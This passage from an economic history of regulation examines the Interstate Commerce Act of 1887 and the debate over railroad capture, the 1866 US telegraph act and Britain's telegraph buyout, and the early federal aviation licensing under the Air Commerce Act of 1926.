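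The act required interstate rates to be "reasonable and just" and banned rebates and other favors to particular shippers. Railroads had to publish their rates and keep to them. The short-haul clause, which attracted the most attention, forbade a railroad to charge more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. A new Interstate Commerce Commission could investigate complaints and call witnesses. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* notes that the president appointed the commission's five members for six-year terms. The commission could set aside a rate it found unjust, but the act did not give it the power to prescribe a new one.

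The act did not restrict entry, so federal law let anyone who could raise the money build a railroad next to an existing one. Fink got the ban on rebates, the published rates and a commission, but Congress outlawed the pools he had wanted the commission to protect.

### Kolko's thesis

In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroad executives were the most important advocates of federal regulation throughout the period. For decades, most historians had regarded the 1887 act as a victory for farmers and merchants over the railroads. The executives' pools had failed to stop the price wars, and the states were passing laws that differed from one another and sometimes sharply reduced railroad revenue. A federal commission offered them the prospect of stable rates and protection from state laws. Kolko relied heavily on the executives' letters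 and testimony, and gave as much attention to the amendments of the following thirty years as to the act itself.

Two critics replied to Kolko in 1967. The economist Robert Harbeson objected that Kolko had made a divided industry look united, when railroad executives had supported some versions of regulation and fought others. He also argued that ending price wars and secret rebates could benefit both the public and the railroads, since a shipper who got no rebate could be undersold by a competitor who did.

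The historian Edward Purcell found that many kinds of businesses supported the act, each trying to protect itself in a new national market. New York merchants wanted it because railroads favored rival ports. Railroad men disagreed among themselves, and many accepted a commission because they feared Reagan's bill more. An earlier historian, Gerald Nash, had traced the first version of that bill to independent oil producers in Pennsylvania, who paid higher freight rates than the much larger Standard Oil. They too wanted a rule that would hurt a competitor, but they were the railroads' customers.

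The executives' letters cannot settle the argument, because some executives may have written them only to prevent a harsher law. Share prices and votes provide other evidence.

### What investors expected

Railroad shares rose significantly when the act passed, which Prager reads as support for Kolko. They fell in the 1890s when court decisions severely restricted the commission's powers. If investors had seen the commission as the railroads' enemy, they should have welcomed those decisions. Prager concludes that the railroads valued regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements.

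The political economists Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast offered another reason for the rise. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987), they argue that the short-haul clause could raise a railroad's profits even if no pool survived. Suppose a railroad charges $8 a ton on a short haul, where it has a monopoly, and $5 on a long haul, where it competes with others. It carries 100,000 tons on each and takes in $1.3 million.

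Under the clause, the short-haul rate cannot exceed the long-haul rate. If competition keeps the long-haul rate at $5, the railroad has to cut its short-haul rate to $5 as well, and its revenue falls to $1 million. Because any cut to the long-haul rate may now force a cut for captive customers too, the railroad and its competitors are less eager to cut rates, and the long-haul rate rises. If it settles at $6, the railroad takes in $1.2 million, still less than before the law. If it settles at $7, the railroad takes in $1.4 million, more than before. In both cases, short-haul shippers pay less than they did before the law and long-haul shippers pay more.

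Gilligan and his coauthors then studied monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and a group of coal-mining companies, which shipped mainly over short hauls. They controlled for the stock market, the price level, iron production and bank clearings. In October and November 1886, around the Wabash ruling, the southern railroads gained 10.0 percent beyond what these factors predicted, the coal companies 9.1 percent, and the trunk lines between Chicago and the East 3.3 percent. The other three groups gained between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. With standard errors of about three points for the railroads and nearly five for coal, only the southern gain is clearly different from zero, and the coal gain is borderline.

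Gilligan and colleagues also used these gains to test Kolko's explanation against their own. If the act had mainly repaired broken pools, the railroads whose pools broke down most often should have gained the most, but they did not. Railroads gained more in regions with high returns on capital, which the researchers took as a sign of local monopoly, and less in regions with valuable farmland, where farmers had more influence over state regulators. These comparisons are weak evidence because they cover only five groups of railroads.

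The 1990 journal version was more cautious about the clause itself. The commission's first short-haul decisions, in the spring of 1887, reversed some of the railroads' gains, but the pattern of those reversals was inconsistent with the clause being an important source of the gains.

### Why members of Congress voted for it

*Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), by the same three authors, describes the act as a bargain. Short-haul shippers had the stronger position in the House and railroads in the Senate, so a law could pass only if it gave something to each. To test this, they tried to predict how each representative voted on the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, and on final passage, from the economic character of the constituency. Their measures included the amount of railroad capital, the return on it, the value of farmland, and whether the district lay north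 and west of Chicago. Members from states with more railroad capital and higher returns tended to prefer Cullom's bill, and members from states with more valuable farmland tended to prefer Reagan's. Members from north and west of Chicago, where shippers benefited from low long-haul rates, tended to oppose Reagan's bill.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reran the test and added the position of each member of Congress on a two-dimensional map, which they calculated from the member's recorded votes on every subject. The main dimension ran from southern Democrats, who distrusted large corporations and the gold standard, to New England Republicans. The other separated farm districts from city districts in the North. Poole and Rosenthal compared how many railroad votes they could predict from each kind of information.

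| Share of votes predicted correctly | Reagan's bill against Cullom's | Final passage |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that everyone voted with the majority | 56% | 83% |
| Economic character of the constituency | 81% | 82% |
| Member's general voting record | 92% | 84% |
| Both | 96% | 84% |

The general voting record predicted the close vote much better. On final passage, no method did appreciably better than assuming everyone voted with the majority, because so many members who disliked the compromise voted for it anyway.

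These figures reflect a regional pattern. The former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 votes to 4, and without them it would have failed. Earlier scholars had concentrated on the routes between Chicago and New York, probably because members of Congress spent most of the debate on them. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that nobody needed to persuade the South. They also point out that many northern seats changed hands from one election to the next. In 1882 the Democrats gained 70 seats out of 325. When a seat changed party, its representative's vote on a question like this was likely to change too, although the district's farms and railroads were the same.

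The railroad votes helped to decide where each member stood on the map, so using the map to explain those votes could be circular. To check, Poole and Rosenthal rebuilt the main dimension from 161 earlier votes, only four of them on railroads. It still predicted 87 percent of the votes on Reagan's bill. But a member's general outlook may itself rest on economic interest. Northern investors increasingly controlled the southern railroads after the Civil War, and Poole and Rosenthal note that regulation could therefore shift money from North to South as well as lower rates. In that case the southern votes were self-interested, but they served the interest of the whole region against the North.

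### Why the tests disagree

The three tests partly measure different things. Share prices show who investors expected would gain, and votes show which members supported the law. Southern Democrats who disliked northern railroads could have passed a law that raised those railroads' profits, perhaps without realizing it, so Prager's findings are compatible with Poole and Rosenthal's. Together, their results would mean that the railroads gained from a law their opponents passed, which differs from Kolko's claim.

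Gilligan and his coauthors think the Wabash ruling broke a deadlock between the House and the Senate, and that railroad shares rose that autumn because investors expected a federal law. Poole and Rosenthal think Congress was going to pass some bill anyway, and Kolko thought so too. If they are right, investors learned less from the ruling about federal regulation. But the ruling also immediately freed interstate traffic from state regulation, which alone would have raised share prices. We can't tell from a two-month rise how much came from relief at the end of state regulation and how much from hopes for federal regulation.

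Prager's results are harder to explain this way, because shares fell when the courts weakened the commission in the 1890s. The results do not show which part of the act investors valued. The ban on rebates, the published rates and the short-haul clause could each have softened competition, and all three depended on a commission with some authority.

### The commission after 1887

The commission at first read the short-haul clause strictly. In a June 1887 ruling it acknowledged few exceptions, and some years later it reported that it had ended flagrant violations everywhere except parts of the Southeast. Charles Perkins, who ran the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, wanted to abolish the commission. Olney wrote his 1892 letter to Perkins, advising him to leave the commission alone.

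The Supreme Court weakened the commission more than the railroads had. In 1897 it ruled that the act gave the commission no power to set future rates. In the Alabama Midland case, the same year, it ruled that competition at the farther end of a route could make the circumstances of the long and the short haul dissimilar. Long-haul rates were lower because of competition, so this exception covered almost every case the clause was meant for. In a third ruling that year, the court applied the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, to railroads that agreed on rates. After these rulings, the commission had little power left over the railroads, but the railroads could no longer use pools to set rates together.

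Congress rebuilt the commission in stages, and the railroads supported some changes and opposed others. The Elkins Act of 1903 punished both railroads that paid rebates and shippers that accepted them. Railroads were tired of paying rebates to powerful shippers such as Standard Oil, and by Kolko's account the Pennsylvania Railroad's lawyer drafted the bill. It is the clearest case in this history of industry drafting. Most railroads opposed the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set maximum rates. In 1910 Congress put the short-haul clause back into effect.

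From 1910 to 1917 the railroads' costs rose, but the commission repeatedly refused to raise the maximum rates they could charge. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, found that several of these refusals caused significant falls in railroad share prices. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, during the First World War, their share prices rose sharply. Investors apparently preferred government operation to regulation by the commission. Kolko's book covers the years up to 1916, so his thesis fits the last years of that period worst.

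### Licenses for tracks and trucks

Control of entry came only after the war. In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress returned the railroads to their owners and set out to keep them solvent. A railroad now needed a certificate from the commission, based on public need, before it could build new track or abandon old track. This certificate was an economic license, and it came 33 years after the original act. The commission could now set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. It could also approve pools, 41 years after Fink testified in favor of legalizing them.

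By then the main threat to the railroads was the truck, which needed no track and little capital. The railroads campaigned for federal regulation of trucking, which the commission also wanted. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 applied the certificate system to interstate trucking companies that served the general public. Under its grandfather clause, companies already operating on June 1, 1935, were entitled to a certificate for their existing routes. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and established companies could argue before the commission that the public did not. Stigler's figures on the shrinking number of truckers come from this system.

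Congress created a regulator to restrain the railroads, later made it responsible for their financial health, and then gave it authority over trucking, the industry that was taking their business. That sequence matters more than any clause of the 1887 act. Kanazawa and Noll describe the act as the blueprint for later federal statutes on electric power, communications and aviation. Congress copied one clause, which left journeys within a state to that state's regulators, almost word for word into the laws on trucking, pipelines and airlines.

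The restrictions lasted until Congress loosened them in 1980. It abolished the commission in 1995, according to the Cato Institute's *Railroad Performance Under Staggers Act*.

### Answers to the five questions

Farmers asked for the state laws, and farmers, merchants and oil producers asked for a federal one. Some railroad executives also asked for a federal law. Fink did so in 1879, when the Granger laws were mostly defunct and Congress was far from agreeing on a bill, so he can hardly have been trying only to limit the damage. But he was asking for legal pools, and many other executives either wanted no law or came to support one when Reagan's bill looked likely to pass.

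Two members of Congress and their committees wrote the text. The railroads got a commission and a flexible short-haul clause instead of strict rules that shippers could enforce in court. But they failed to stop the ban on pools, the provision they objected to most, which counts against capture. The case for capture is stronger for 1903, when a railroad did the drafting, and for 1935, when the railroads sought limits on someone else.

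Short-haul shippers gained, and so did at least some railroads for the first few years. Long-haul shippers probably paid for part of these gains. Their rates rose moderately after 1887, though strong demand for freight could account for some of the increase.

The act protected the public, but only temporarily. Short-haul rates fell soon after it passed, and the worst discrimination became rarer. From 1897 until 1910 the short-haul clause was nearly useless, and until 1906 the commission could reject a rate but not set a new one.

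New railroads could enter the industry freely under the 1887 act. The obstacles were the cost of track and existing railroads' habit of building lines first. From 1920 a railroad needed the commission's permission to build, and from 1935 a new trucking company needed the commission's permission to carry freight for the public between states.

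## The telegraph: a US law aimed at the incumbent, and a British buyout

Congress passed its first general telegraph law in 1866, two decades before it regulated the railroads. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, opposed the bill and lost. Britain bought out its telegraph companies a few years later. By the time each government acted, private firms had run the telegraph for about twenty years. In the United States, states and cities had made the rules during that period.

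### State laws and local monopolies

The federal government could have owned the American telegraph from the start. In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build an experimental line between Baltimore and Washington. Morse then offered the government his patent for $100,000. The government declined, and the postmaster general doubted that a telegraph could ever cover its costs. Morse and his partners licensed the patent to private companies instead, and regulation fell to the states.

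Nonnenmacher (1996), in *Law, emerging technology and market structure*, divides the state laws into periods of promotion, regulation and monopoly, and finds that the courts had little success enforcing these laws. Private contracts had more influence on which companies survived. Telegraph companies bought patents, signed exclusive contracts with railroads and the press, and refused to connect their lines to competitors'.

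In 1848, New York passed a law that let any group of investors form a telegraph company. The historian Richard John, in *The New York Telegraph Act of 1848 and the Culture of Entrepreneurship*, argues that it changed how people in the business tried to make money. Morse's first partners had relied on his patent to fend off competitors. Hiram Sibley, who built up Western Union after the law passed, relied instead on close ties with railroads, which owned the best routes for poles and wires. Because the law made it easy to start a company, an established firm did better by controlling the routes a new company would need.

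Some governments did restrict entry directly. Many states and cities required a telegraph company to get a franchise, an economic license to build and operate within their borders, and some gave it to only one company. According to the economist Aaron Honsowetz, California in 1852 gave one company a 15-year exclusive right to the line joining San Francisco, San Jose, Stockton, Sacramento and Marysville. In 1865 the Franklin Telegraph Company had so much trouble getting a franchise in New York City that it merged with a company that already had one. Cities could also charge competitors different amounts, because courts treated the payments as privately negotiated. Governments imposed these conditions for reasons ranging from bribery to raising revenue to protecting customers.

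The public also wanted some of the early rules. In *What Happens When the States Regulate First*, Parinandi (2023) found that states with mass public schooling were more likely to regulate the telegraph in the 1840s and 1850s. He suggests that paying taxes for schools got people used to the idea that government should act for the public good. The correlation doesn't show who wrote any particular statute.

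### Seventy-five companies become one

By 1851 the United States had 75 telegraph companies and 21,147 miles of wire. Four companies competed between New York City and Buffalo. Nonnenmacher reports in *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* that rates on that route fell by more than half as new firms entered.

But service was poor. A message from Boston to St. Louis could pass over the lines of five companies, none of which accepted responsibility if it arrived garbled or not at all. Western Union's 1869 pamphlet *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems* describes Boston merchants waiting until the second or third day for an answer from Chicago, because clerks in New York, Buffalo and Detroit each had to copy out the message and hand it to another company.

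Investors did badly too. Lindley's *Norvin Green and the Telegraph Consolidation Movement* follows two companies that built competing lines to New Orleans by way of Louisville. Neither could pay its expenses. By May 1850 one owed $90,000, and the sheriff had seized some of its offices. The two merged in 1853, and the new company rebuilt its lines, started paying dividends within a year and paid more than 20 percent in 1856. Customers probably got better service from the merged company, but they lost the competition that had kept rates down. These effects are hard to separate in every telegraph merger of the period.

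In 1857 the six largest telegraph companies divided the country among themselves and promised not to build in one another's territory. Green, who ran the merged company and later became president of Western Union, had led the effort. The agreement worked no better than the railroad pools did later. One member set out to control the Atlantic coast that same year, and by 1864 mergers had left only two of the six, Western Union and the American Telegraph Company.

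### The subsidy of 1860

Congress next legislated on the telegraph to get a line built to the Pacific. The *Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860*, reprinted by the Central Pacific Railroad Photographic History Museum, required the secretary of the treasury to invite sealed bids for a line from Missouri to San Francisco and to pay the lowest bidder up to $40,000 a year for ten years in exchange for the government's use of the line. The builder could also use public land along the route.

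The conditions protected customers fairly well. The company could charge no more than $3 for ten words, had to accept messages from everyone, and had to send messages from connecting lines in the order they arrived. The act gave the builder no exclusive right and left Congress free to offer the same terms to others.

Sibley, by then president of Western Union, won the contract when the other two bidders dropped out. His companies finished the line on October 24, 1861, and soon merged into Western Union. At $3 a message, $40,000 a year would pay for about 36 messages a day. Western Union later complained that the government had sent more than it paid for.

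The drawback that Stigler saw in cash subsidies did not apply here, because only Western Union collected this one. Western Union also didn't need an exclusive right in order to benefit, because a second company would have had to build a line across the same plains and mountains to compete for customers that Western Union already had.

### The act of 1866

In the spring of 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors, the American Telegraph Company and the newer United States Telegraph Company, which had been losing nearly $10,000 a month. Nonnenmacher estimates that Western Union had more than 90 percent of the market after the mergers. Wolff, in *Western Union and the Creation of the American Corporate Order, 1845–1893*, calls it the first corporation to monopolize an industry nationwide.

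John Sherman, the Ohio senator whose name is on the antitrust law of 1890, proposed a bill to help the National Telegraph Company, a new competitor to Western Union. His older brother Charles sat on National's board. The bill would have allowed National to build along any post road, a route Congress had designated for carrying mail. In return, the company would give the government cheap telegrams and agree to a method for setting a price if the government ever wanted to buy it. Sherman argued that only a company with special privileges could compete with Western Union. Senators James Grimes of Iowa and John Conness of California objected to favoring a single firm, and Sherman amended the bill to cover any company that accepted its terms.

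The amended bill became law on July 24 as *An Act to aid in the Construction of Telegraph Lines*. It has four main provisions:

- Any telegraph company organized under the laws of any state may build and operate lines along post roads, over federal land and across navigable rivers, and may take timber and stone for them from public land.
- Government telegrams go first, at rates that the postmaster general sets each year.
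- A company may not transfer its rights under the act to another company.
- From July 1871 the government may buy all the lines and property of any company that has accepted the act, at a price fixed by five appraisers. The postmaster general chooses two of them, the company chooses two, and those four choose the fifth.

To use these rights, a company only had to file a written acceptance with the postmaster general. Before the act, investors building a line from New York to Washington might have needed permission from five states and every large city on the way, and one refusal could stop them. The courts later interpreted the federal right as enough on its own, though the company still had to reach terms with landowners.

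The House passed the bill by only 72 votes to 62, according to Voteview's *39th Congress > House > Vote 311*. Honsowetz (2019), in *Pro-consumer Legislation Supported by Elites*, gives two reasons it passed even though one large company usually defeats millions of scattered customers. Some Republicans had ties to wealthy people who expected to profit from the act, and the states of the former Confederacy, whose Democrats might have voted against it, had no seats in Congress that summer. Sherman's brother and his fellow investors fit Yandle's account of bootleggers well, but they wanted to enter the industry, and the law they got also helped every other newcomer.

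### The rivals and Western Union's share

Honsowetz (2015), in *Federal Preemption and Deregulation of the United States Telegraph Industry*, finds that rival firms used the act to enter the market and compete with Western Union. Western Union's own pamphlet of 1869 supports him. It lists eleven other companies, to show that Western Union had no monopoly. The larger ones included:

| Company | Capital | Route in 1869 |
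|---|---|---|
| Atlantic and Pacific | $5,000,000 | New York to Chicago |
| Pacific and Atlantic | $3,000,000 | Philadelphia to Cincinnati |
| Bankers and Brokers' | $1,050,000 | New York to Washington |
| Franklin | $1,000,000 | Boston to Washington |
| Western Union | $40,347,700 | National |

Rates had fallen by as much as 50 percent on some routes in the past year, and Western Union acknowledged that they had fallen most where it faced competitors. The list doesn't prove that the act caused companies to enter the market. Franklin was already operating before 1866, and the Morse patent had expired, which made it cheaper for anyone to start. Still, these companies were building along the busiest routes in the country only three years after the mergers.

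Honsowetz estimates that Western Union owned 80 percent of the telegraph wire in the United States and Canada in 1869. This is lower than Nonnenmacher's figure for 1866, partly because it includes Canada, which had about 7 percent of the two countries' wire. New lines built by rivals may explain some of the remaining difference.

Few of the rivals lasted. From 1874 the financier Jay Gould turned the Atlantic and Pacific into a serious competitor, mainly to get control of Western Union. According to a review of Wolff's book in the June 2014 *Journal of American History*, Gould announced that he would compete with Western Union, bought its shares when the price fell, and then persuaded its main owner, William Vanderbilt, to buy the competing companies. By 1881 Gould controlled Western Union. A more durable rival, the Postal Telegraph Company, appeared in the 1880s and at times had between 10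 and 20 percent of the market. Western Union bought it in 1945, when the telephone was already replacing the telegraph.

Western Union's average charge per message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, a much larger fall than in prices generally, but between 30 and 40 cents of every dollar it took in was still profit. Customers gained from cheaper technology and occasional competition, but a company under constant threat from new competitors could hardly have kept such margins for three decades.

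Economic historians disagree about how much the act mattered. Nonnenmacher concludes that the few telegraph regulations that passed either helped Western Union keep control or went unenforced. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, accepts that the act was a limited compromise but thinks historians dismiss it too easily. One senator, B. Gratz Brown, called the proposals before Congress that year an "entering wedge" against the monopoly, and Wolff considers the debate a bold response to something Americans had never seen before. By accepting the act, Western Union also conceded that the federal government had a legitimate interest in how the company ran the telegraph.

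Honsowetz makes the largest claim for the act, arguing that once companies could no longer rely on local franchises to keep rivals out, they invested in technology instead. Western Union bought a system for sending two messages at once over one wire in 1872, and later bid against Gould for Thomas Edison's four-message version. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell were trying to send still more messages over a wire when they arrived at the telephone. The bidding war depended on Western Union having a rival, but even a secure monopolist would want to send more messages over each wire, so the telephone is weak evidence for the act.

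### The incumbent uses the law

Western Union accepted the act in June 1867, less than a year after failing to block it, and then used it against a much smaller company.

The Pensacola Telegraph Company, with capital of $5,000, ran a line from Pensacola, Florida, toward Alabama. In January 1866 its directors told their lawyers to draft a charter for the Florida legislature to enact. The legislature did so that December, giving the company the "sole and exclusive privilege" of running telegraph lines in two counties. Western Union was therefore wrong to say in its 1869 pamphlet that no state had granted exclusive privileges. In 1874 a railroad gave Western Union permission to build along its track through the same two counties, and the Pensacola company sued to stop the work.

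In *Pensacola Tel. Co. v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Western Union, holding that Congress's power over interstate commerce and the mail extends to new inventions such as the telegraph. A state therefore could not exclude an out-of-state company that had accepted the 1866 act and had the landowner's consent. By then all railroads were post roads by law, so the ruling covered nearly every valuable telegraph route.

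Western Union, the nation's dominant telegraph company, had used a law written against it to break a local monopoly, which supports both Honsowetz's view that the courts enforced the act and Nonnenmacher's that it helped Western Union. But Hughey (2014), in the book review *Explores 'important, defining narrative'*, quotes Wolff's judgment that the ruling also took away Western Union's best legal weapon, court orders against railroads that broke their exclusive contracts with the company. If a state could not reserve a railroad's route for one telegraph company, it was hard to argue that a private contract could.

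### The option to buy

The purchase clause let the government threaten the industry, but Western Union used it too. In 1868 Representative Elihu Washburne of Illinois proposed a government line from Washington to New York that would charge 15 cents for ten words. Western Union replied that Congress had made a bargain in 1866 when the companies agreed to sell at a fair price. The government therefore had to buy them or leave them alone, and could not ruin them by competing without compensation. A House committee accepted this argument and voted unanimously against the bill. Later bills failed too. According to the journal review, many of Western Union's shareholders sat in Congress.

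The postmaster general, John Creswell, recommended a purchase in 1872 and again in 1873, and a dispute over the price followed. He estimated that the government could build an equally large system for $11,880,000. Western Union's president replied in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, dated December 1873, that the existing companies were worth at least $50 million on the stock market.

The two men were measuring different things. Rebuilding cost covers poles, wire and labor, while market value also includes the profits investors expect. Some of Western Union's profits came from having so few competitors, so if the appraisers had used share prices, the public would have paid extra for the monopoly it was trying to end. According to the journal review, the clause also encouraged Western Union's owners to push up the share price to discourage a purchase, though the company was already doing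 so for other reasons. The government never used the option.

### Britain buys the companies

Britain's three largest telegraph companies behaved somewhat like a single dominant firm. In 1865 they agreed on common rates and ended the flat one-shilling charge that the newest of them had offered. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, complained of high prices and errors and asked for a state telegraph. Newspapers also objected, because the companies controlled the supply of telegraphed news. Frank Ives Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, wrote the reports that made the case for a state purchase. He first estimated the cost at about £2.5 million.

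The companies dropped their opposition once Parliament settled the price. Under the Telegraph Act of 1868, the Post Office would pay each of the main companies 20 times its net profit for the year ending June 30, 1868, with additions in some cases. A company that had made £50,000 would receive £1 million. In safe bonds at 3 percent, that sum would earn £30,000 a year, less than before but without the risk of price wars, broken cables or new inventions. The act of 1869 gave the Post Office a legal monopoly of inland telegrams, and it took over the lines early in 1870.

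The companies received about £5.7 million in total, more than double Scudamore's first estimate. Railways received further payments for the telegraph business they gave up. By Western Union's figures, British telegraphs took in £512,707 in 1866, so the owners received roughly ten times that year's revenue. They sold six years before Bell patented the telephone.

Western Union praised the British purchase in 1869, saying that Parliament had doubled the owners' own valuation and satisfied "the most exacting" of them. In fact, the estimate that doubled was the buyer's. Western Union had a motive to exaggerate, since it wanted Congress to think that a government should either pay generously or stay out. But the formula did favor the sellers, because it assumed that a year of profits earned under agreed rates would continue for decades.

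The Post Office charged one shilling for 20 words to anywhere in the country. Telegrams in 1866, including foreign ones, had cost about one shilling and nine pence on average. The number of messages rose from 5.8 million in 1866 to 16.5 million in 1872. American traffic grew much more slowly, from about 12.9 million messages in 1866 to more than 20 million a year by late 1873.

The profits on which Parliament based the price did not continue. By 1873 the Post Office had spent more than £800,000 of savings bank deposits on the telegraph, and the postmaster general resigned after Parliament investigated. That July Scudamore expected total investment to pass £10 million by March 1875, but he still thought the telegraph would earn enough to pay 3 percent interest on it. Western Union's president, again a hostile witness, predicted that it would not earn even 1 percent and claimed that receipts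 had fallen short of working expenses every year since the purchase.

### The five questions in two countries

In the United States, a senator and the backers of one would-be competitor asked for the 1866 act, and the incumbent opposed it. In Britain, merchants and newspapers asked for a state telegraph, and the government department that would run it took up their case.

Sherman's first draft favored a single firm, but other senators made him open it to all companies. Private drafting succeeded in Florida, where a company's lawyers wrote the law granting it a monopoly and the legislature enacted it. In Britain, the Post Office prepared the legislation, and the companies focused on the clause that set what they would receive.

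American telegraph users gained when new companies entered the market after the act, and so did some investors in those companies, who sold out to Western Union. Western Union lost its local protections but gained access to other companies' territory and an argument against government competition. In Britain, the shareholders gained most clearly. People who sent telegrams gained from lower rates, partly at the expense of taxpayers, most of whom seldom sent any.

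The protection promised under both laws was against high prices, and neither law dealt with safety. The British public got that protection sooner and more evenly. American rates also fell, though the 1866 act did not limit what companies could charge the public.

The two countries differed most in whether new firms could enter the business. After 1866 anyone could start a telegraph company in the United States, and several people did. But a newcomer needed connections across the country to compete for long-distance messages, and most ended up as part of Western Union. In Britain, the 1869 act closed the inland business to private firms, and the firms it shut out had agreed to the buyout price.

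## Aviation safety: pilot and aircraft licenses under the Air Commerce Act of 1926

Western Union fought the telegraph law of 1866, but American aircraft makers and airlines spent five years asking Congress to regulate them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, the country's first federal law on commercial flying, gave them pilot examinations, aircraft inspections and a federal regulator. Its licenses covered safety, not economic matters.

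### Flying before the act

After the First World War the government sold thousands of surplus military planes cheaply. Former army pilots bought them and flew from town to town selling rides. No federal law required these barnstormers to be licensed or their planes to be inspected. *Taking Off* (Johnson 2011), a history of American aviation policy between the wars, describes pilots who navigated by following railroad tracks, and crashes that killed passengers and spectators. By the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

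Professional pilots also died in large numbers. The Post Office took over the army's airmail service in August 1918. Only eight of the first 40 pilots it hired were alive eight years later.

The industry blamed the barnstormers for its poor reputation. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, its main trade association, counted 1,200 civilian planes in the United States in 1922 and said that established companies operated half of them. Time's *Aeronautics* column reported that the chamber attributed 12 accidents and seven injuries to those companies, and 122 accidents and 100 injuries to "gypsy" pilots. That is 2 accidents for every 100 company planes and about 20 for every 100 gypsy planes. Gypsy pilots probably did have more accidents per plane, since many flew worn-out planes and neglected repairs. But the chamber represented the established companies, and it did not adjust for how far each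 group flew.

Insurers had little data on aviation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Policies of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* urged the industry, insurers and government to compile proper statistics so that airlines could get the insurance they needed at affordable rates.

### Why the makers wanted inspectors

In June 1921 more than fifty aircraft makers, airline executives and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership in aviation. Herbert Hoover, the new secretary of commerce, called several of their organizations to Washington the next month. One was the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which makers had formed in 1917 to share their patents. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts that critics had attacked it as an illegal trust. Insurers also attended. Hoover wrote that December that aviation was the only industry that favored its own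 regulation by the federal government. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, thinks he was exaggerating to enliven a congressman's speech. Some railroad executives had also asked for federal regulation forty years earlier.

Aircraft makers supported federal licensing mainly because the public was afraid to fly. Barnstormers' crashes frightened the customers of careful firms too, and no maker could solve that problem by building better planes. The makers hoped that a federal certificate would force out bad designs and persuade the public to trust the rest. They also feared a patchwork of local laws, because states and cities had been regulating flying since 1908.

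The third reason was money for lights and landing fields. Hoover argued that a railroad could pay for its own track because it could keep competitors off it, but that no airline would build beacons because its rivals' pilots could steer by them too. He thought the government should light the airways, as it had long provided lighthouses for ships.

Aircraft makers may also have had a self-interested motive, since inspections that grounded old planes would have removed their cheapest competition. A surplus plane cost a few hundred dollars, and in the early 1920s even large orders for new ones were for fewer than ten planes.

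Not everyone in the business wanted strict rules. The trade magazine Aviation Week (1925), then called *Aviation*, warned makers and operators that such rules might seriously affect commercial flying. The next month it printed a letter from a pilot who thought only licensed pilots should carry passengers.

Congress passed none of the aviation bills before it between 1921 and 1924, despite the industry's enthusiasm. Johnson thinks public indifference was the obstacle, because legislators felt no pressure to act, whereas Stigler's theory would suggest that a small, interested group gets its way when the public is indifferent. Legislators felt more pressure after February 1925, when Congress let the Post Office hand its airmail routes to private contractors, whose safety then became the government's concern too. In September President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under Dwight Morrow to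 study aviation. It recommended federal inspection of aircraft, federal licensing of pilots and a new bureau in the Commerce Department, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. Coolidge backed the recommendations and signed the act on May 20, 1926.

Seyer (2014) argues in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System* that foreign governments were partly responsible for the American rules. Many countries agreed on common flying rules in a 1919 convention. The United States stayed out because of the convention's ties to the League of Nations, but American pilots were crossing into Canada, and Seyer argues that the need for matching rules led Americans to adopt the convention's principles anyway. If so, some kind of federal licensing would probably have come even if aircraft makers had never asked for it.

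### What the act required

William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former army flying instructor, wrote much of the bill. He was also general counsel of National Air Transport, an airmail contractor he had helped organize in 1925. In August 1926 he became the first head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch, which administered the act. After leaving office in 1929, he represented airlines as a private lawyer.

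The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the secretary of commerce these main duties:

- **Aircraft.** Register planes and rate their airworthiness. The secretary could demand a plane's design, calculations and materials, but could also accept reports from qualified people whom the manufacturer employed.
- **Pilots and mechanics.** Examine them periodically and issue certificates.
- **Traffic.** Set safe altitudes and rules to prevent collisions.
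- **Airways.** Designate routes and equip them with lights and other aids, but not airports. The secretary could give nobody an exclusive right to use an airway.
- **Accidents.** Investigate their causes and publish the findings.

Anyone who broke the rules faced a $500 penalty. The act also protected applicants from a hostile or slow regulator. If the department refused someone a certificate, that person could ask for a public hearing, which had to take place within 20 days. The secretary then had ten days after the hearing to decide. If the department missed either deadline, the refusal was invalid.

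Starting on October 4, 1926, the department met with the industry to discuss and revise its draft rules, which took effect on December 31. A pilot could apply for a transport, industrial or private license, and had to pass a medical examination, a written test and a flight test. Transport and industrial pilots also needed a set number of hours flying alone. Private pilots at first needed none, though the department later required ten.

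Aircraft owners, pilots and mechanics who applied for licenses by May 1, 1927, could carry on as before until July 1 while the Commerce Department considered their applications, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*

The act left a large gap in licensing because it required registration only for planes in interstate or foreign commerce, and only registered planes had to have a certificate and a licensed pilot. A barnstormer who sold rides within one state could fly without registering his plane or getting a license, although he still had to obey the federal traffic rules. The industry had complained most about this kind of flying.

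### Did flying become safer?

Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate for the years before the act, because no public body was responsible for counting civil accidents or the miles that civil planes flew. The nearest substitute is the trade association's figures for 1922, which covered every kind of civilian flying. Government analysts later studied 112 accidents to scheduled airliners in the 50 months from January 1934 to February 1938, or slightly more than two a month. Because these figures cover a different kind of flying, and airlines flew far more in the 1930s, the two sets do not show whether flying had become safer.

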